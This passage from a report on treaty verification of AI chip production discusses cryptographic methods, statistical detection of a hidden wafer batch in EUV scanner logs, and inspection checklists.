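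*Optimistic Verifiable Claims* (2026), which deals with bidding for manufacturing contracts, warns that the extra computing and complexity of these methods can be hard to accommodate in a routine process that needs quick answers. Speed matters less for a treaty, but complexity is still a problem because few inspectors could judge the mathematics, and an error in the software might let a false claim pass. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they mature, although proving AI calculations is much harder than proving a wafer total. One system that Cankaya cites took 803 seconds on a GPU to prove a single pass through a medium-sized language model.

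*OreProof* (Hrabar, Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for tracing gold that may be the published system closest to a factory's problem. It lets a supplier prove that its gold came from an approved source or reached a minimum purity. In an open version, an outsider could work out the trading partners, purity and refining yield from the public data, but not the price. In the zero-knowledge version, the outsider could work out none of the four directly. The prototype committed to 2,000 events with four Merkle roots in about 14 seconds, most of which it spent waiting for a public blockchain. A factory could avoid that wait by sending its roots straight to the verifier.

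Hrabar and colleagues warn that the timing of events and the size of batches can still reveal information. A factory that published a root after every 1,000 wafers would reveal its output to anyone who counted the roots. It should instead publish one root at the same time each day and add empty records so that every tree is the same size.

### Joint computation on encrypted data

Zero-knowledge proofs work when one party holds all the data, but sometimes two or more parties need to combine figures that each wants to keep secret. For example, a group of states might have a common cap on AI wafers but refuse to tell each other how many each makes.

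Suppose three states made 40, 25 and 35 thousand wafers. Each state splits its number (40, 25 or 35) into three random-looking shares and sends one share to each of three computers. A state's three shares add up to its number if you drop the thousands digit of the sum.

| State | Secret figure | Share for computer 1 | Share for computer 2 | Share for computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 612 | 305 | 123 |
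| B | 25 | 480 | 94 | 451 |
| C | 35 | 207 | 733 | 95 |
| Sum without the thousands digit | | 299 | 132 | 669 |

The computers publish only the bottom row. Those three numbers add up to 1,100, and dropping the thousands digit leaves 100, the correct total. No computer can work out a state's figure from the share it received, and the owners of all three computers would have to collude to recover that figure from the shares. If the states want to know only whether the total is below the cap, the computers can keep the total itself secret too, though comparing numbers takes more communication than adding them.

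In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers used this method in an auction to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. Three computers calculated the market price in about half an hour without revealing anyone's bid. A related technique, homomorphic encryption, lets a single computer calculate with encrypted numbers. It can be thousands of times slower than ordinary computing, though this would hardly matter for adding up a few totals.

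For scanner records, the most useful application may be to compare the factory's pass count with ASML's. The two companies would learn whether their counts agreed without exchanging them. A factory that could repeat the comparison might try numbers until one matched ASML's count, then declare that one. Both sides should therefore commit to their figures first and run the comparison only once.

A state or factory could still enter a false figure. To prevent this, each party would have to attach a zero-knowledge proof that its figure was the sum of its signed records, and this requirement makes the method the most complicated of the five. If only two states take part, each can work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the published total. With three states, any two could pool their figures and work out the third.

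## Judging a declaration: a worked case

The factory with 20 EUV scanners declares its output for the year but leaves out 100,000 large AI chips, counting each working die as one chip. Those chips required about 2,600 wafers, which took 52,000 EUV passes. The scanners made about 24.5 million passes in the year, so the undeclared chips accounted for 0.2 percent of their work.

A verifier has to decide whether the scanners' records are consistent with the declaration. Rework and test wafers make this hard, because both add passes that yield no additional chips.

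### Rework is far larger than the batch

If 2 percent of the passes were rework, that would be 490,000 passes, about nine times as many as the hidden batch needed. Published rework rates are scarce. Sha, Hsu and colleagues (2006), in *A dispatching rule for photolithography scheduling with an on-line rework strategy*, simulated a Taiwanese factory that made memory and logic chips. They assumed that 3 percent of wafers needed rework after the inspection that follows developing. At that rate, the example factory would make about 735,000 rework passes a year, or 14 times as many as the batch needed. The 3 percent figure is twenty years old, and the rate at a modern EUV factory could be quite different.

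Rework is also too common to be suspicious in itself. If wafers had a 3 percent chance of needing rework at each of 20 passes, 46 percent would need it at least once.

A large amount of rework would do no harm if the verifier could predict it and subtract it, but even a small error in the prediction is as big as the batch. If the verifier expects a rework rate of 3.0 percent and the true rate is 3.2 percent, it will be wrong by 49,000 passes. Sha and colleagues kept the rate constant in their simulation, so their work doesn't show how much the rate varies in practice.

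The factory can also change the rate. Factories rework wafers when overlay measurements predict too much yield loss (Mack, 2023), and each factory decides how much loss is too much.

### The discrepancy

The verifier can put its comparison into one number, the discrepancy:

D = E − N − R − T

E is the number of passes in the logs, and N is the number the declared wafers needed. R and T are the rework and test passes the verifier expects. A positive D means the logs contain more passes than the declaration explains, and a negative D means they contain fewer, perhaps because records are missing or another machine did some of the work.

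R and T should come from rates that the two sides agreed on after an earlier period of close inspection. If the verifier used the factory's own figures for the year, the factory could add 52,000 passes to its test figure and bring D back to zero.

The table uses 3 percent for rework and 5 percent for tests. It assumes the factory had the same amount of unfinished work at the start and end of the year.

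| | Honest year | Year with the hidden batch |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the logs (E) | 24,500,000 | 24,500,000 |
| Passes for declared wafers (N) | 22,540,000 | 22,488,000 |
| Expected rework (R) | 735,000 | 735,000 |
| Expected tests (T) | 1,225,000 | 1,225,000 |
| Discrepancy (D) | 0 | 52,000 |

A real honest year would not come out at exactly zero. Nobody appears to have published how far it would stray, so the figure used here is invented: a standard deviation of 25,000 passes a month. That is 1.2 percent of a month's passes, or about 15 percent of the month's expected rework and tests. If each month varies independently, good and bad months partly cancel out, and the standard deviation for a year is

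√12 × 25,000 ≈ 86,600 passes.

The hidden batch is only 0.6 times as large as this, so it would usually be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. A rate that was wrong all year would make detection even less reliable, because that error wouldn't cancel out.

### Where to set the alarm

If honest discrepancies follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 5 percent of them will be more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero. A verifier that accepts one false alarm every 20 years at an honest factory would therefore set its yearly alarm at a discrepancy of about 142,000 passes. The hidden batch would trigger that alarm only 15 percent of the time.

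With that alarm level, the factory would have to hide much more before the yearly total was likely to reveal it.

| Hidden chips | Their EUV passes | Chance of a yearly alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 52,000 | 15% |
| 270,000 | 142,000 | 50% |
| 540,000 | 285,000 | 95% |

To have a 95 percent chance of catching 100,000 chips, with the same rate of false alarms, the verifier would need a yearly standard deviation of about 15,800 passes. It would have to predict the factory's rework and testing to within about 0.8 percent, which seems hopeless.

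Testing every month would be no better, even though a month has less variation. A wafer takes about three months to process, so the batch's passes can't all fall in one month. Spread over three months, they add about 17,300 a month. The verifier would also have twelve chances a year to raise a false alarm, and would have to set a stricter level to compensate.

| Test | Alarm level, in passes | Chance of an alarm in an honest year | Chance of an alarm in a year with the batch |
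|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 142,000 | 5% | 15% |
| Monthly, strict | 66,000 | 5% | 11% |
| Monthly, loose | 41,000 | 46% | 64% |

The strict monthly test is slightly worse than the yearly one. The loose test catches more, but it would also raise an alarm at an honest factory almost every other year. The main advantage of monthly testing is speed, because inspectors who respond to a monthly alarm may still find the wafers in the building.

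The 5 percent used so far is only a convention. The alarm level should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Let B be the size of the batch in passes, q the chance that the factory is hiding one, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing the batch. If σ is the standard deviation, the alarm level with the lowest expected cost is

t = B/2 + (σ²/B) × ln[(1 − q)F / (qM)]

If q is 5 percent and missing the batch is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best yearly alarm level is about 119,000 passes. This level gives a false alarm in 9 percent of honest years and catches the batch 22 percent of the time. Compared with never raising an alarm, the test reduces the expected loss by only about 6 percent.

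If missing the batch is a hundred times as bad, t falls to about −214,000. More than 99 percent of honest years would exceed that level, so using the formula amounts to inspecting the factory every year, whatever the totals are.

All this depends on an alarm leading to a visit. If it led straight to a public accusation, a false alarm would do far more harm, and the verifier would have to set the alarm threshold so high that it would catch almost nothing. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied the inspection rules of 33 arms control treaties and recommend continuous monitoring for AI, with anomalies triggering visits. They want some triggers to be automatic, because states have tended not to request a formal challenge inspection when a great power protected the suspected violator. They leave calibrating the triggers to future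 work.

### Matching passes wafer by wafer

Since the verifier can't detect a batch of this size from the totals, it has to account for the passes one wafer at a time. It could do this inside the factory to protect trade secrets. Every pass in the logs should match a layer of a declared wafer, a documented rework or a documented test.

A reworked wafer can be recognized by records of a first exposure, a failed measurement, a machine stripping the resist, and a second exposure of the same layer. The verifier would need to match these records to individual wafers, because factories usually split off the wafers that need rework from the rest of the lot. Sha and colleagues explain that the good wafers may wait for the others or go on without them, and that the reworked wafers may rejoin the lot at a later step or continue alone. They also report that the industry had not adopted two of these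 arrangements because the wafers would be too hard to trace. This is encouraging, because a factory that needs to trace its own wafers will have most of the records the verifier wants.

Test exposures can cause double counting. Factories commonly expose a single wafer from a production lot and inspect it before exposing the rest. If the result is poor, engineers adjust the scanner and try again, and the factory later redoes the bad layer on that wafer. One production wafer can therefore have passes of all three kinds. The verifier should assign each pass to only one category so that it isn't subtracted twice.

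This matching largely removes the need to estimate how much rework there was. The remaining problem is clerical error. If one pass in 10,000 failed to match for innocent reasons, such as a lost message, there would be about 2,450 unmatched passes in the year. The hidden batch would add 52,000, more than 20 times as many.

Hidden wafers would also leave a different pattern from innocent errors. An innocent error would mostly affect one pass of a wafer or lot, while a hidden wafer would have 20 passes that match no declaration. A factory might try to avoid this by giving a hidden wafer the same identifier as a declared one, but the records would then show a wafer that needed rework on all 20 layers, when the average is 0.6.

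Inspectors would still need random checks inside the factory to catch wafers that have no records.

### What the batch leaves in other evidence

Most other evidence has the same weakness as the pass total, because the verifier would be looking for a very small change in a very large number.

| Evidence | What the hidden batch adds | What it has to stand out from |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers bought | 2,600 | More than 1.1 million a year; the factory uses 2,600 in less than a day |
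| Electricity for EUV scanners | About 0.3 gigawatt-hours | About 135 gigawatt-hours a year |
| Packaged processors | 50,000, if each has two dies | The number that the declared dies could make |
| High-bandwidth memory | 400,000 stacks, at eight for each processor | The number that declared processors need |
| Data centre power | About 100 megawatts, if each chip is similar to Nvidia's H100 | Other large sites, if the chips are together |

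Blank wafer counts and electricity readings can't settle this case. An ordinary change in the factory's stock of blanks could easily exceed 2,600, and no meter reading would be precise enough. Wasil and colleagues similarly think that coarse energy data may reveal only large violations at data centres. Both kinds of evidence would be much more useful against a factory that hid a tenth of its output.

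Packaging records are the most promising. A packaging plant counts good dies individually, after the factory has tested them, so rework and yield no longer distort the comparison. There are also few companies to check. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for leading AI chips and that three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. A state that did its own packaging, or a chip that used ordinary memory, would escape part of this check.

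Finding the chips after installation is less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, so 100,000 chips at one site should be visible, but they might not be if they were split among 20 sites of 5 megawatts each. Counting chips worldwide wouldn't help, because 4.5 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in a count they cite could not be traced to a particular company. That is 45 times the size of the hidden batch.

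### When the factory changes its rework rule

In the first of three possible outcomes, the factory is honest but the discrepancy changes anyway. On 1 July the factory adopts a new rule for deciding which wafers to rework, and the rework rate falls from 3 to 2 percent.

Such changes do happen. Lopez-Gomez (2024) proposes judging a wafer by the number of dies whose predicted overlay is within the limit, instead of by the usual whole-wafer statistic, and reports less rework on two layers. Allgair (2003) estimated from work at Motorola that better targets for measuring overlay could avoid rework amounting to more than 1 percent of production, almost five times the size of the hidden batch.

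The logs show about 122,500 fewer passes in the second half of the year than the verifier expected, so D is negative. An alarm triggered only by positive discrepancies would not go off. But the drop is large enough to conceal two batches the size of the hidden one. If the factory had made the hidden batch in those months, D would still be about −70,500 and the year would look unremarkable.

The verifier can check this explanation by applying the old rule to the factory's stored overlay measurements and counting how many more wafers the factory would have reworked. If the count is close to 122,500 and the change appears in the process-control software with the right date, the new rule explains the discrepancy. Electricity and purchase records would not help with this check.

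The verifier may then accept the explanation and use the 2 percent rate from July onwards. It still has to match the individual wafers before it can draw any conclusion about a batch of 2,600. A factory could also tighten its rule, which would raise D by a similar amount and look like two hidden batches. In that case, each extra rework should correspond to a failed measurement.

### When test wafers become chips

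In the second outcome, the factory makes the hidden batch on its declared scanners and records the wafers as tests. The log entries are otherwise genuine. Test passes rise from 1,225,000 to 1,277,000, a 4 percent increase that the factory could attribute to a new process.

The label is easy to apply. FabTime's *Cycle Time Management Newsletter* (2021) describes how the company's software for chip factories sorts wafer movements by who owns the lot, such as production, engineering or test, and puts rework in its own category. Someone at the factory decides who owns each lot, so a verifier should ask for the history of that entry. A lot that changed from production to test halfway through would deserve a closer look.

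Matching the passes narrows the search because few genuine test wafers have all 20 EUV layers, in the right order, with the reticles of a real product, as the hidden wafers do. Suppose the factory has 200 honest lots of complete test wafers and 104 hidden lots. If inspectors examined 10 of these 304 lots at random, they would have more than a 98 percent chance of finding at least one hidden lot. They would need about 1,800 random checks across the factory's whole output to get similar odds.

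The factory then has to present the wafers or prove what happened to them. A receipt from a scrap company is weaker evidence than the wafers, because the factory might arrange a false one. If the wafers are gone, the next things to check are the packaging records, and the dies might still be at the packaging plant.

If the factory can't account for the lots, the verifier may conclude that its declaration is false for those wafers. Before concluding that the wafers held AI chips, the verifier should inspect the reticles, or dies from the same batch.

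Even if inspectors find the test wafers in a storeroom, the factory could package any working dies on the complete wafers after the inspectors leave. A treaty should require the factory to destroy complete test wafers under observation or count them towards its limit.

### When a scanner has no records

In the third outcome, the factory has a twenty-first scanner that the verifier doesn't know about. At 200 passes an hour, this scanner could make all the EUV passes for the hidden batch in 260 hours, or about 11 days. If it were used as heavily as the others for a year, it could expose about 61,000 wafers, enough for 2.3 million working dies. A state that went to the trouble of hiding an EUV scanner would probably use it to make more than 100,000 chips.

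What the logs show depends on how the factory uses the hidden scanner. If the hidden scanner prints 5 of the 20 EUV layers and the declared scanners print the rest, the logs contain 39,000 passes on undeclared wafers, and each wafer's history is missing layers. If the hidden scanner prints all 20 and a separate set of machines does the remaining work, the logs are complete, every pass matches and D is zero, so no analysis of the declared records will reveal the hidden production.

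Settling this requires evidence from outside the records, such as ASML's inventory, the factory's purchases or a search of the building. A full year of production would be easier to detect from purchases than a single batch. Inspectors who search the building should follow the tracks that carry wafers between machines.

Nuclear inspectors learned this lesson, according to Baker, when their older system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to having nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, and Baker knows of no major failure of the strengthened version. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not currently make leading AI chips, because a factory capable of making them would be too large and complex to hide. If they are right, an unrecorded scanner is most likely to be inside or next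 to a declared factory, where inspectors already have a reason to go.

If inspectors find the machine, the verifier may conclude that the declaration is incomplete, even without knowing how many wafers the machine exposed. If they find nothing, the verifier should conclude only that the records of the 20 declared scanners agree with the declaration and that a search of the site found no others.

### Putting the evidence together

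Suppose a verifier initially sees a 5 percent chance that the factory is hiding a batch of this size. If the yearly total raises no alarm, the verifier should lower that estimate only to 4.5 percent, so passing this test is almost no evidence that the factory isn't hiding one. An alarm should raise the estimate to about 13 percent, which is enough to justify a visit but far too low for an accusation.

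Now inspectors ask to see complete test wafers and the factory can't provide them. If that would happen at 80 percent of cheating factories and 2 percent of honest ones, the odds of cheating become 40 times higher, and the probability of cheating rises to about 86 percent. These percentages are invented, but a missing wafer is much stronger evidence than a surprising total, and most reasonable changes to the numbers would not reverse that order.

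The calculation is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. A factory that lost a database might have both a strange total and missing test wafers for the same innocent reason.

### A checklist for scanner evidence

Somebody who has to accept or reject a declaration on the basis of scanner records could ask:

1. Who drew up the list of scanners, and has anyone outside the factory checked it against the vendor's sales and the building itself?
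2. Who could have changed the records before the verifier's copy became safe from editing?
3. How many passes match no declared wafer, rework or test, and do they belong to the same wafers?
4. Where did the expected rates for rework and testing come from, and has the factory changed its rules since?
5. What is the smallest hidden batch that the check would probably have caught? If nobody can answer, the result is no evidence that a smaller one doesn't exist.
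6. Have inspectors seen the complete test wafers, or good evidence of what happened to them?
7. Which of the supporting records come from people the factory and its government don't control?
8. Does the proposed verdict cover only the scanners, dates and products that somebody actually checked?

A bad answer to the first or second question is a reason to reject the records as proof of total output, even if the numbers agree closely. A bad answer to any of the others is usually a reason to ask for more evidence or a visit before deciding.
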